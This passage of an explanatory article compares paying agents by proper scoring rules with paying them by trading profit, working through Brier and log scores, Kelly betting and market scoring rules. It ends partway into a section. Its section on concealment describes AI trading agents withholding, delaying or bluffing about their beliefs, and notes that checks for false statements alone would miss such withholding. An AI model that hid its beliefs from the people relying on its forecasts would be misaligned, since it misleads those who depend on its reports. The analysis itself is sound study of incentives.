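# Why agents rewarded for trading profit conceal beliefs that scoring rules would elicit

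## What are the two ways of paying an agent for what it believes?

Belief elicitation means getting an agent, which may be a person or a computer program, to disclose how likely it thinks an uncertain event is. Companies, governments and researchers often want this probability from someone who knows more than they do, and they have two established ways of paying for it. The first is to ask for the probability and, once the outcome is known, pay by a formula called a scoring rule. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known scoring rule in 1950 to check weather forecasts. The second is to let the agent trade in a market on the event and keep its trading profit, which is what its position pays at the end minus what the position cost. Prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket work this way, and many people read their prices as forecasts.

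An agent that knows more can expect to earn more under either arrangement, but the two treat disclosure differently. A scoring rule pays the agent for the number it reports. A trading agent profits by buying at a low price before others learn what it knows, so revealing that information first would raise the price it pays.

### One belief, two payments

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new product will launch on time. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) describes a market where employees trade a contract that pays 1 dollar if the product launches by the planned date and nothing otherwise. Say the contract's price is 0.50, and one agent believes the product has an 80% chance of launching on time.

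*ExpEcon Methods* (Healy, 2026), a set of lecture slides on experimental economics, defines belief in terms of choices. An agent believes an event has an 80% chance if it is indifferent between a prize it gets if the event happens and a lottery with an 80% chance of winning the same prize. Because the definition refers only to choices, it applies to programs as well as people.

The agent's belief differs from the price because the agent has private information, which means it knows something about the outcome that the others do not. Economists model private information as a signal, a random variable related to the outcome. Here the signal might be a favourable test report on a critical component. If everyone starts at 50%, and such reports appear four times as often before punctual launches as before late ones, an agent that has read the report should move to 80%.

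To pay by score, the company asks the agent to report the probability that the launch will be on time, then pays 1 dollar minus the squared gap between the report and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the launch is on time and 0 if it is late. The squared gap is the Brier score, and lower is better. To pay by profit, the company lets the agent buy contracts without asking for a probability. The table shows the results in dollars, assuming the price stays at 0.50 however much the agent buys.

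| What the agent does | Launch on time | Launch late | Expected, at an 80% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports 80% | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Reports 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Reports 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Buys one contract | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.30 |
| Buys ten contracts | +5.00 | −5.00 | +3.00 |

The important comparison is between actions within each kind of payment, not between the sizes of the two kinds, because the company could multiply the score by any amount. Of the three reports, the true belief has the highest expected payment. A scoring rule is proper if, for every belief, no other report has a higher expected payment than the true one, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one.

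No particular purchase corresponds to a belief of 80% in the same way. While the price stays at 0.50, the agent expects more profit from buying more contracts, and so would an agent with a belief of 60% or 99%. Healy gives the example of a 100-dollar bet for or against an event, where the agent's choice shows only whether its belief is above or below one half.

Profit also doesn't require an accurate forecast. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who puts 90% on an event whose true chance is 60%, when the market price is 0.50. The forecast is off by 30 points and the price by only 10, so the forecaster's expected Brier score is worse than the market's. Yet each contract bought at 0.50 earns the forecaster 10 cents on average, because the forecaster has picked the right side. Gu and colleagues also report the opposite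 mismatch on leaderboards that turn AI forecasts into trades, where several agents beat the market on standard scores but every agent lost money.

All these calculations assume that the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it values a gamble at its average payoff. For example, an agent might be offered a choice between 75 dollars for certain and a bet that pays 100 dollars if the launch is on time. A risk-neutral agent that believes an on-time launch is 80% likely takes the bet, which is worth 80 dollars to it. A cautious agent with the same belief may take the 75 dollars, and an observer who assumed risk neutrality would wrongly conclude that its belief was below 75%. This problem affects both scores and trades.

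### When the agent's own order moves the price

To trade, an agent buys or sells contracts, and someone has to take the other side. Often this is a market maker, a person or program that quotes prices and trades with anyone who accepts them. On Kalshi and Polymarket, the agent buys from an order book, a list of standing offers from other traders. A large purchase uses up the cheapest offers or leads the market maker to raise its price. The change in price that an order causes is called its price impact.

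Suppose the price of the launch contract rises by one cent for every ten contracts the agent buys. To raise the price from 0.50 to 0.80, the agent must buy 300 contracts at an average price of about 0.65, for an expected profit of about 45 dollars. If the price had stayed at 0.50, the expected profit on the same 300 contracts would have been 90 dollars, so price impact halves the agent's expected profit.

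Above 0.80, another contract costs more than the agent expects it to pay. A myopic agent, which maximises only the reward of its present move, therefore stops buying there, and anyone watching can infer its 80% belief from the price. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) uses an automated market maker in which a risk-neutral myopic trader does best by trading until the price equals its belief. In that case, rewarding the agent by score or by profit leads to the same disclosure.

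An agent that expects to trade again must also consider that once the price is 0.80, it will have no cheap contracts left to buy tomorrow, and other traders may have copied its purchase by then. Galanis built this contrast into the instructions for AI agents, telling some to maximise their payoff in the current round and others to maximise their total payoff over all the rounds in which they traded.

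If all traders are rational and risk-neutral, start from the same prior beliefs and can win only each other's money, nobody will sell to an agent that probably knows better. An offer to buy is itself evidence that the contract is worth more than the offer, so trade never starts. One solution Chen and colleagues describe is for a sponsor to subsidise an automated market maker and accept a loss. The market scoring rule does this by paying each trader the score of the new price minus the score of the price it replaced, which combines the two kinds of payment.

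The other way out is noise traders, whose orders have nothing to do with private information. They may need cash or enjoy betting. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) introduced the standard model of a market with such traders. Its market makers see only the total of all orders, so they cannot tell an informed purchase from a random one. The informed trader profits at the noise traders' expense by trading so that the price reflects its information only gradually.

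### Four meanings of concealment

The benchmark for concealment is truthful betting, in which the agent immediately moves the price to its own belief. In the running example, the agent buys at once until the price reaches 0.80. It can depart from truthful betting in four ways, which do different kinds of damage.

The agent can trade less than its belief warrants. For instance, if it believes the probability is 0.80, it can buy until the price reaches 0.60 and then stop. The price has moved in the right direction, but anyone who takes 0.60 as the agent's belief will be 20 points too low.

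The agent can also delay its trade. If it waits until the last hour and then moves the price to 0.80, the closing price is as informative as truthful betting would have made it, but people who needed the forecast earlier had only the price of 0.50 to go on. In *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets*, Chen, Reeves and colleagues use the term "strategic reticence" for delayed trading, partial trading and not trading at all.

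The agent can also bluff by trading against its belief. It sells at 0.50, hoping that others will take the sale for bad news and push the price down further, so that it can buy more cheaply afterwards. The agent believes each contract is worth 0.80, so selling ten at 0.50 loses it at least 3 dollars in expectation. The bluff makes sense only if later purchases from misled traders bring in more than that.

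Finally, the agent can conceal its belief when communicating with others, by saying nothing or by saying something false. In some of the markets that Galanis ran, the AI agents could post public comments and leave private notes for their own later rounds, so an experimenter can compare an agent's comments with its notes. Economists call such comments cheap talk because posting them is free and commits the agent to nothing.

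An agent can conceal a belief without lying by trading less, trading later or staying silent. These are all forms of withholding, which means failing to act on or state private information, or doing so late or only in part. Any orders the agent places still agree in direction with its belief, and a buyer in an anonymous market doesn't have to explain its trades. A rule against lying therefore doesn't prohibit most withholding. Checking an AI system only for false statements could catch a false comment but would miss an agent that bought half of what its belief warranted.

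### Payment as a training reward

An AI agent has no use for money, so "paying" one usually means either writing a goal into its instructions, as Galanis did, or training it on a reward.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation, using a reward, a number that the training software assigns to what the policy produces. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) had a language model write eight answers to each forecasting question, each ending in a probability. Software scored every answer against the real outcome, subtracted the average score of the eight, and adjusted the model so that answers above the average became more likely and answers below it less likely. This adjustment changes the model whether or not the model wants the reward. An incentive result,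 such as the result that a true report earns the highest expected score, identifies the best policy under a given reward, so it predicts what training favours only if training finds that policy. Training might not find it, because training is finite, can reinforce only answers that the model happens to produce, and relies on single outcomes, which can mislead. For example, if a launch with an 80% chance of being on time is late, a report of 20% scores better than a report of 80%. Turtel and colleagues trained one model separately on five strictly proper scoring rules and obtained five forecasters that differed in calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen.

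Similarly, even where withholding beliefs is the most profitable policy, a model trained on profit may never learn to do it, or may learn only a crude version. A habit learned in trading also may not carry over when somebody asks the model for advice. The mathematics of incentives cannot settle these questions without empirical evidence.

The choice between rewarding an agent with trading profit and rewarding it with a scoring rule now matters in practice. In September 2026 the investing app Public announced that its users could have AI agents trade prediction-market events (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). The owner of such an agent presumably wants profit, so the agent serves the owner by keeping its belief out of the price. Someone who wants a forecast needs the agent to reveal that belief. Rewarding only correct answers can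 fail that person too. A model that earns one point for each correct yes or no does best to answer yes whether its belief is 80% or 99%, and it loses nothing by sounding certain. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that rewarding correctness alone does not penalise overconfidence, and reports that adding the Brier score to a correctness reward improves both accuracy and calibration.

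The choice of reward can change what the company with the product launch does next. Suppose advertising is worth booking only if the chance of an on-time launch is above 70%. If a scoring rule leads the agent to report 80%, the company books the advertising. But an agent rewarded for trading profit may stop buying at 0.60 to save the rest of its profit for later. If the company relies on that market price, it doesn't book the advertising, even though nobody has told it anything false.

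## Why does a proper scoring rule make the true belief the best report?

When the company pays $1 minus the Brier score, an agent that believes the launch has an 80% chance of being on time expects to earn more by reporting 80% than by reporting 50% or 100%. Showing that the rule is proper requires making this comparison for every possible belief and report.

An agent believes an event has probability p and reports r. The outcome y is again 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a scoring rule pays the agent S(r, y). The agent's expected score is therefore p·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·S(r, 0). The rule is proper if r = p maximises this expectation for every p, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. A flat fee is proper but not strictly proper, because every report earns the same. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, state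 the definition for whole probability distributions, so it also covers forecasts of quantities such as tomorrow's temperature.

### The proof for the Brier score and the log score

With probability p the launch is on time and the Brier penalty is (1 − r)². With probability 1 − p it is late and the penalty is r². The expected penalty is therefore

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

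An agent that believes an event has probability p and reports r expects a Brier penalty of p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The first term comes from uncertainty about the outcome, and the report doesn't affect it. The second is the squared gap between the report and the belief, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. At a belief of 80%, the first term is 0.16. Reporting 100% adds 0.04 to the expected penalty, and reporting 50% adds 0.09.

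If the gap were not squared, an agent could gain by exaggerating. The company would then pay 1 minus the gap, which is r dollars for an on-time launch and 1 − r dollars for a late one. Healy uses this linear rule as an example of an improper one. An agent with belief p expects a payment of (1 − p) + r(2p − 1), which rises with r whenever p is above one half, so an agent with a belief of 51% would do best to report 100%.

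The log score is the logarithm of the probability the agent reported for the outcome that occurred. If the agent believes an event has probability p and reports r, its expected score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). The slope in r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above p, so the expected score peaks at r = p. The table compares the three rules for an agent with an 80% belief.

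| Report | Expected Brier penalty (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) | Expected linear payment (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.17 | −0.526 | 0.62 |
| 80% | 0.16 | −0.500 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 0.17 | −0.545 | 0.74 |
| 100% | 0.20 | minus infinity | 0.80 |

If the agent reports a 100% chance of an on-time launch and the launch is late, its log score is minus infinity, while its Brier score is finite. As Healy notes, no rescaling can fit a score of minus infinity between 0 and 1, so a company paying real money by the log score would have to keep reports away from 0 and 100%.

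### The curve behind every proper scoring rule

Both rules are built the same way, which is easiest to see on a graph with the agent's belief on the horizontal axis and its expected payment on the vertical axis. Each possible report gives a straight line. When the company pays 1 dollar minus the Brier score, the line for a report of 80% rises from 0.36 at the left edge, where the agent is sure the launch will be late, to 0.96 at the right edge, where it is sure the launch will be on time. The line for a report of 50% is flat at 0.75.

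An agent does best by choosing the report whose line is highest at its belief. The highest points of all the lines form a curve, G(p), which gives the expected score of an agent with belief p that reports optimally. This curve is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards, because it is the upper edge of a set of straight lines. If the rule is proper, the line for report r touches the curve at belief r and never rises above it, so the line is a tangent.

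The argument also works in reverse. Take any convex curve and pay the agent according to its tangents:

S(r, y) = G(r) + G′(r)(y − r),

where G′(r) is the slope of the curve at r. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so an agent with belief p cannot do better than the tangent at p, and the rule is proper. If the curve has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it only once and the rule is strictly proper. For the company's payment the curve is G(p) = 1 − p + p². At a belief of 80% its height is 0.84 and its slope is 0.6, and extending the tangent to the two edges gives the familiar payments of 0.36 and 0.96.

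An agent who misreports loses the vertical distance between the curve and the tangent, which mathematicians call a Bregman divergence. This distance is (r − p)² for the Brier score and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, for the log score.

Gu and colleagues credit this characterisation to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. The statistician Leonard Savage developed it in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery later set out its relationship to convex analysis and Bregman divergences. Healy presents Savage's argument by building the curve from a menu of bets. The menu starts with the 100-dollar bet for or against an event, and the choice shows only whether the belief is above or below 50%. If the menu also includes 75 dollars for certain, the choice shows whether the belief is below 25%, between 25% and 75%, or above 75%. Each further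 option narrows the range, and with a continuous menu the choice reveals the exact belief.

### A score as a bundle of small bets

The connection with betting goes further, because any proper score is equivalent to a collection of bets at prices that the agent cannot influence. Suppose the company draws a price q at random between 0 and 1 dollar after the agent has stated r. If q is below r, the agent buys one launch contract at price q. Otherwise it buys nothing. The contract pays y, so a purchase earns y − q. Adding up these profits over all prices from 0 to r gives

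yr − r²/2.

When the reward is yr − r²/2, an agent that expects y to equal p on average expects a reward of pr − r²/2. This equals p²/2 − (r − p)²/2, so it is highest when r = p, and a misreport lowers it by half the squared gap between r and p. That penalty is half the one under the Brier reward, −(y − r)², because yr − r²/2 equals half the Brier reward plus y/2, and the report doesn't affect y/2.

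An agent that believes an event is 80% likely expects to earn 32 cents if it reports 0.80. If it reports 0.60, it expects only 30 cents, because it misses the contracts priced between 0.60 and 0.80, each of which would have brought an expected profit. If it reports 1.00, it also expects 30 cents, because it buys the contracts priced above 0.80 at an expected loss. Misstating its belief cannot get the agent a better price, because the report determines only whether it buys.

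Economists call this device the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, after the three researchers who introduced it in the 1960s to measure how much people value something. Experimenters often present it as a price list. In Healy's version, each of 100 rows offers a choice between 8 dollars if the event happens and a lottery that pays 8 dollars with a stated chance, from 1% in the top row to 100% in the bottom row. The participant names the row at which to switch from the event to the lottery, and the experimenter picks one row at random and carries out the participant's choice in that row. Someone who believes the event is 80% likely but switches at row 60 gets the worse option in the rows between 60 and 80 and gains nothing in the others.

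The bets can be weighted differently at different prices. The Brier score gives every price the same weight, while the log score gives price q a weight of 1/(q(1 − q)). That weight is about 25 times as large at 0.01 as at 0.50, which is why the log score penalizes mistaken near-certainty so heavily. Any nonnegative weights yield a proper score, and the score is strictly proper if every range of prices carries some weight. This integral form comes from *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989), whose method covers all proper scoring rules and all simple choices between two decisions. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a more accessible proof and relates the integral to Bregman divergences.

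The weights also have a practical meaning, because a bet at price q resembles a decision with a cut-off at q. The company's advertising decision has a cut-off of 70%, so if an agent believes 80% but reports 65%, the company makes the wrong choice. The same report would do no harm to a decision with a cut-off of 50%. The philosopher Levinstein explains, in a discussion of Schervish's theorem, that averaging the losses over all the decisions that might depend on a belief produces a proper scoring rule. A company could in principle choose its scoring rule based on where its cut-offs lie.

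This equivalence shows that betting does not by itself cause concealment. The agent facing random prices stakes money on the outcome and profits from knowing more than the price reflects, yet it still does best by revealing its exact belief. The 45 dollars that the agent expected from buying 300 contracts between 0.50 and 0.80 is the same kind of sum, with ten contracts at each cent. Concealment is profitable in a market because buying now can worsen the agent's later prices, and random prices rule out that effect.

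### Why small lies are cheap

The proof shows that the true belief is the best report, but not that it is much better than nearby reports. Under the Brier score, the expected loss from misreporting is the square of the difference between the report and the belief. With 1 dollar at stake, an agent that believes 80% loses a hundredth of a cent in expectation by reporting 79%, 1 cent by reporting 70%, and 4 cents by reporting 60%. These losses are small enough that an agent may give a somewhat wrong report to avoid the effort of working out its belief precisely, or because it has a slight reason to prefer a different answer.

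Changing the formula doesn't solve this problem. The loss from a small lie depends on how sharply the curve G bends at the agent's belief. If all payments must lie between 0 and 1 dollar, every tangent must stay between those heights, so its slope must be between −1 and 1. The slope of the curve can then rise by at most 2 in total as the belief moves from 0 to 100%. The Brier score spreads that rise evenly over all beliefs. Healy concludes that any other rule with the same limits on payment gives a weaker incentive than the Brier score at some belief. The price list, for example, imposes only half the Brier score's penalty for a small lie when the prize is the same. To strengthen the incentive where it most needs precision, the company must either weaken it elsewhere or raise the stakes.

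### What the proof assumes

The calculation treats the score as the agent's only concern, the belief p as fixed and the outcome y as something that the company will learn. This amounts to five conditions:

- The agent is risk-neutral.
- It has no other stake in the report. A manager whose budget depends on a confident forecast does not meet this condition.
- It cannot influence the outcome, for instance by delaying a launch that it has forecast to be late.
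- Its score depends only on its own report and the outcome, and not on how rivals score, as it would in a contest that rewards only the best forecaster.
- The company eventually observes the outcome and pays accordingly.

Healy points out that the company can multiply the score by any positive number, or add a fixed bonus for an on-time launch and a different one for a late launch, without changing which report is best. For the bonuses, this holds as long as the agent cannot affect the launch.

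A program trained to raise its average score has a risk-neutral training objective. People are often not risk-neutral, and experimenters have worked hardest on this condition. Suppose a cautious person values money by its square root, so that a payment four times as large feels only twice as good. If this person believes the launch has an 80% chance of being on time, their best report under the company's scheme is about 74%. Compared with reporting 80%, this pays a little less if the launch is on time and more if it is late.

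Savage suggested keeping the payments small, since people are nearly risk-neutral over small sums, or paying in chances of winning a prize instead of money. The economists Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui developed the second idea in 2013 as the binarized scoring rule. With a prize of 8 dollars, someone who reports 80% gets a 96% chance of winning it if the event happens and a 36% chance if it doesn't. Since the only possible payments are 8 dollars and nothing, anyone who prefers 8 dollars to nothing wants the highest overall chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk. If they believe the event is 80% likely, reporting 80% gives them an 84% chance of winning, and no other report gives a higher chance.

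Early tests of paying in lottery chances were favourable. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012) found evidence in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* that it made people report beliefs as if they were risk-neutral. Hossain and Okui found that their rule outperformed the ordinary Brier payment. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) obtained the same result in *Replication* when they assigned different people to each rule.

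The binarized rule still requires the participant to combine their own belief with the stated lottery chances, as in 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 36% = 84%. With a price list, the participant only has to prefer a report that gives them a better option in some rows and a worse one in none. *Explaining the BDM* (Healy, 2018) recommends this approach over an ordinary scoring rule, which requires participants to be risk neutral.

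### What people do when they see the incentives

An experiment can test whether a scoring rule elicits people's true beliefs only if the experimenter knows those beliefs. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) therefore told participants the probability they were asked to report. In each of ten rounds, a computer selected a red or a blue urn. Students at the University of Pittsburgh knew the chance of red, for example 80%, and used a slider to report how likely red was. The binarized rule then determined their chance of winning $8.

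All four groups learned that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning, but they differed in how much else they learned about the payment. The first group saw the chance of winning under each colour for any report they considered. The second saw the same information and also had a calculator that combined the two chances into one. The third read a description of the payment procedure without numbers, and the fourth was told nothing more. Each group had 59 or 60 members. The table shows how often their reports differed from the probability they had been given.

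| What participants learned about the payment | All rounds | Chance of red was 50% | Chance of red was 20%, 30%, 70% or 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning chances for every report | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| Winning chances and a calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| Description without numbers | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy is best | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

Seeing the incentives roughly doubled the rate of false reports. The whole increase came from rounds in which the true chance was not 50%, and most of the additional false reports were too close to 50%. A fifth group, which started with no numbers but saw its chances of winning after each round, made false reports 21.7% of the time in the first two rounds and 34.2% in the last two.

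A participant who knows that red has an 80% chance may be tempted to report a number closer to 50%. Reporting 70% instead of 80% raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue, and lowers it only from 96% to 91% if the urn is red. Overall, the chance of winning falls by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents. Some participants wrote that they had stayed at 50% because this secured a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the computer had picked. Risk aversion should not matter under this rule, and participants' measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported.

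Danz and colleagues also ran a test that didn't ask about beliefs. They told 162 people the chance of red and had them choose from a menu of paired lotteries with the same payoffs as the binarized rule. Most did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. When red had a 20% chance, about half chose a pair whose chances of winning under the two colours were closer to equal than those of the best pair. This suggests that many people don't evaluate such lotteries as the proof requires, even when nobody asks them to state a probability.

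Using another scoring formula would not remove the temptation to hedge. Healy shows that under any smooth, strictly proper rule, an agent with an 80% belief that shifts its report slightly towards the centre gains four times as much in the unlikely outcome as it loses in the likely one. The likely outcome is four times as probable, so the two effects cancel for an agent that weighs them by probability, but someone who looks only at their sizes will want to hedge. Danz and colleagues found a similar pattern with the ordinary Brier payment in money: showing people the incentives raised the rate of false reports at uneven probabilities from 25.6% to 39.2%.

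These distortions can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition. When participants had not seen the payment numbers, men put their chance of winning a tournament 15 percentage points higher than equally able women did. When participants had seen them, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant.

In *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, Healy and Kagel dispute how general the problem is. They had pairs of people agree on a report and read their chat messages for signs of deliberate misreporting. Of 61 pairs paid by the binarized rule, 8 discussed reporting something other than what they believed, compared with 3 of 61 pairs using a price list. When participants answered alone, 96.6% of those paid by the binarized rule correctly reported a 60% chance of drawing a red marble, slightly more than among those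 who saw no payment details. Healy and Kagel attribute most errors on harder questions to confusion.

Healy and Kagel also ran a version of Danz and colleagues' Pittsburgh experiment online and concluded that the results depend on the interface. Their participants typed answers instead of using a slider, which may have prevented some inexact reports. They stress that this was not an exact replication, since the participants, instructions and screens all differed. An imprecise slider could explain some of the false reports in Pittsburgh, but not the difference between groups that used the same slider. Even when Danz and colleagues ignored errors of up to 5 points, people who saw the incentives misreported probabilities other than 50% in 40.6% of cases. Healy and Kagel's simplest probability questions had answers of 50% and 60%, which leave little or no room to move towards the centre. High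 accuracy on those questions is therefore weak evidence against the hedging that Danz and colleagues found at 20% and 80%.

Another of Healy and Kagel's results complicates the case for scoring rules. They paid 60 people by a lottery version of the improper linear rule. Anyone who believed 60% should have reported 100%, but nearly 90% of those answering alone reported 60%. People seem to tell the truth partly because they dislike lying or don't study the payment, so truthful answers under a proper rule don't prove that the rule produced them. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarizes an online comparison by Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon, which likewise suggests that elaborate incentives don't always yield better data than simply asking.

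Both sides nevertheless give similar practical advice. Healy and Kagel recommend explaining the payment in the instructions, keeping its details off the screen where people answer, and telling participants that truthful answers maximise their expected earnings. The Pittsburgh group that read only a description without numbers did almost as well as the group told only that accuracy was best.

Danz and colleagues suggest asking a coarser question when that is enough. The company with the advertising decision needs to know only whether the chance of an on-time launch is above 70%, so it could offer the agent a single contract at a price of 0.70. An agent that believes the chance is 80% would lose 10 cents in expectation by declining the contract, but only 1 cent by lowering its report from 80% to 70% under the Brier payment. The single bet reveals less about the agent's belief, but it ties the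 whole payoff to the distinction the company needs.

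## What does a profitable trade reveal about the trader's belief?

How much a trade reveals about the trader's belief depends on why the trader stops buying. It may have reached a limit on its position, it may want to protect its wealth, or the price may have risen to what it believes the asset is worth.

### A fixed price and a limit on the position

Suppose the launch contract costs 50 cents no matter how many anyone buys, and the company lets each trader hold at most 100. A risk-neutral trader with a belief of 55% expects to earn 5 cents on each contract, and one with a belief of 95% expects to earn 45 cents. Both do best by buying 100 contracts. The company can infer that each belief is above 50%, but it can't tell the two traders apart, even from their profits, because both earn 50 dollars if the launch is on time and lose 50 dollars if it is late.

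*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used such a limit when it gave AI models real money to trade on Kalshi. Each model could put at most 15% of its account into any one market, which kept it from losing everything on one trade. The limit also meant that a risk-neutral model would stake the same amount on an event priced at 0.60 whether it believed the event's probability was 65% or 90%.

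A decision not to trade can reveal more than a purchase. Buyers usually pay slightly more than sellers receive, and according to Zhang and colleagues, this gap is often 2 to 5 cents in prediction markets. Suppose traders can buy the launch contract at 0.52 and sell it at 0.48. A risk-neutral trader that has money and is paying attention but stays out must have a belief between 48% and 52%, while a purchase would show only that its belief is above 52%.

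Without a limit on bet size, a trader that maximises expected profit at a fixed price stakes its entire wealth on any favourable bet. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) points out that a trader that keeps doing this will almost certainly go bankrupt.

### A bettor that protects its wealth

The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956, avoids bankruptcy by maximising the expected logarithm of wealth instead of expected wealth. Suppose a bettor with belief p stakes a share f of its wealth on an event at price q. Its wealth is multiplied by 1 + f(1 − q)/q if the event happens and by 1 − f if it doesn't. The bettor therefore chooses f to maximise

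p ln(1 + f(1 − q)/q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f),

and the best share, when p is above q, is

f = (p − q)/(1 − q).

At a price of 0.50, a Kelly bettor stakes 10% of its wealth if its belief is 55%, 60% if its belief is 80%, and 90% if its belief is 95%. An observer who knows the bettor's wealth can calculate its belief from the stake using p = q + f(1 − q), where p is the belief, q is the price, and f is the fraction of wealth staked. An observer who doesn't know the bettor's wealth can't do this, because a stake of 600 dollars implies a belief of 80% if the bettor has 1,000 dollars but only 65% if it has 2,000.

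The observer must also know how cautious the bettor is. Many bettors stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, either because full stakes make their wealth swing too much or because they distrust their own probabilities. At a price of 0.50, a bettor with an 80% belief who stakes half the Kelly amount bets the same as a full Kelly bettor with a 65% belief. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that betting a fraction of the Kelly amount is equivalent to averaging one's belief with the price. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading agent that stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount. At a price of 0.50, an observer who mistook it for a full Kelly bettor would read its 80% belief as 57.5%.

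Kelly betting also connects profit with the log score. If a bettor with belief p places the Kelly stake at price q, their wealth is multiplied by p/q if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't. With a belief of 80% and a price of 0.50, $1,000 becomes $1,600 or $400. The change in the logarithm of wealth, ln p − ln q or ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − q), equals the bettor's log score minus the log score of the price. Over many markets, a Kelly bettor grows richer exactly when their total log score is higher than the market's.

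Beygelzimer and colleagues also analyse a market in which every trader bets by the Kelly formula. The price is then the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth, and money moves towards the traders with the best log scores. However many events the market covers, its total log score falls short of any one trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of the wealth. For a trader that starts with 1%, the limit is about 4.6. Profit would measure accuracy very well in such a market, but the result requires every trader to follow the Kelly formula and ignore its own effect on the price.

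### A market maker that pays the difference between two scores

The economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes a market in which the trader's own purchases bring the price to its belief. Under this market scoring rule, anyone may change a public probability in return for the difference between the scores of the new one and the old one:

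payment = S(new, y) − S(old, y).

The trader can't affect the score of the old probability, so subtracting it doesn't change which new probability is best. If S is a strictly proper scoring rule, a risk-neutral trader that trades once does best by moving the price to its belief.

With the log score, the payment is b ln(new/old) if the event happens and b ln((1 − new)/(1 − old)) if it doesn't, where b is an amount of money the sponsor chooses. The table shows the results in dollars for a trader who believes the event is 80% likely, when the price starts at 0.50 and b is $1.

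| New price | Launch on time | Launch late | Expected, at an 80% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | +0.182 | −0.223 | +0.101 |
| 0.70 | +0.336 | −0.511 | +0.167 |
| 0.80 | +0.470 | −0.916 | +0.193 |
| 0.90 | +0.588 | −1.609 | +0.148 |

These payments are also trading profits. In the contract version of the market, a trader pays the market maker the increase in a cost function, b ln(1 + e^(x/b)), where x is the net number of contracts that traders have bought so far. The price is the slope of this function. When b is 1 dollar, moving the price from 0.50 to 0.80 takes 1.386 contracts and costs 0.916 dollars. If the launch is on time, the contracts pay 1.386 dollars, leaving a profit of 0.470 dollars. If it is late, the trader loses the 0.916 dollars it paid. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) shows that, in general, a trader's net profit in this market equals the new log score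 minus the old one.

The earlier launch market, where the price rose one cent for every ten contracts, follows the same principle with the Brier score. Buying 300 contracts moves the price from 0.50 to 0.80, at an average price of 0.65. The trader earns 105 dollars if the launch is on time and loses 195 if it is late. Each amount equals 500 dollars times the amount by which the Brier score improves or worsens when the price moves.

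The sponsor can afford this arrangement because each trader pays the previous trader's score. If one trader moves the price from 0.50 to 0.80 and a second moves it to 0.90, the sponsor pays the same total as if one trader had moved it from 0.50 to 0.90. With the log score and a starting price of 0.50, the sponsor never loses more than b ln 2, or about 69 cents when b is 1 dollar, however many people trade.

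In a single trade against such a market maker, profit and score are the same payment, so they create the same incentive. If a risk-neutral trader with enough money conceals its belief in that trade, the reason must lie outside it. One possible reason is the chance to trade again. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) shows that this chance often makes some other strategy more profitable than trading truthfully.

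A trader without enough money can look as if it is withholding information. Moving the price from 0.50 to 0.80 risks 0.916 dollars, so a trader with only 0.223 dollars has to stop at 0.60. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (Fortnow and Sami, 2012) shows that when an event has two outcomes, a trader with a limited budget still moves the price towards its belief. With three or more outcomes, the price may move in a different direction. Traders with different beliefs can then choose the same trade, so an observer can't recover the belief even if all budgets are public. Fortnow and Sami propose a modified market in which traders also deposit and declare their budgets, so that an observer can recover their beliefs.

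### Profit without accuracy

On Kalshi and Polymarket, price impact depends on the standing offers in the order book, so profit need not equal a difference in scores. Gu and colleagues therefore looked for a way of betting that would turn a better score than the market's into profit, regardless of price impact.

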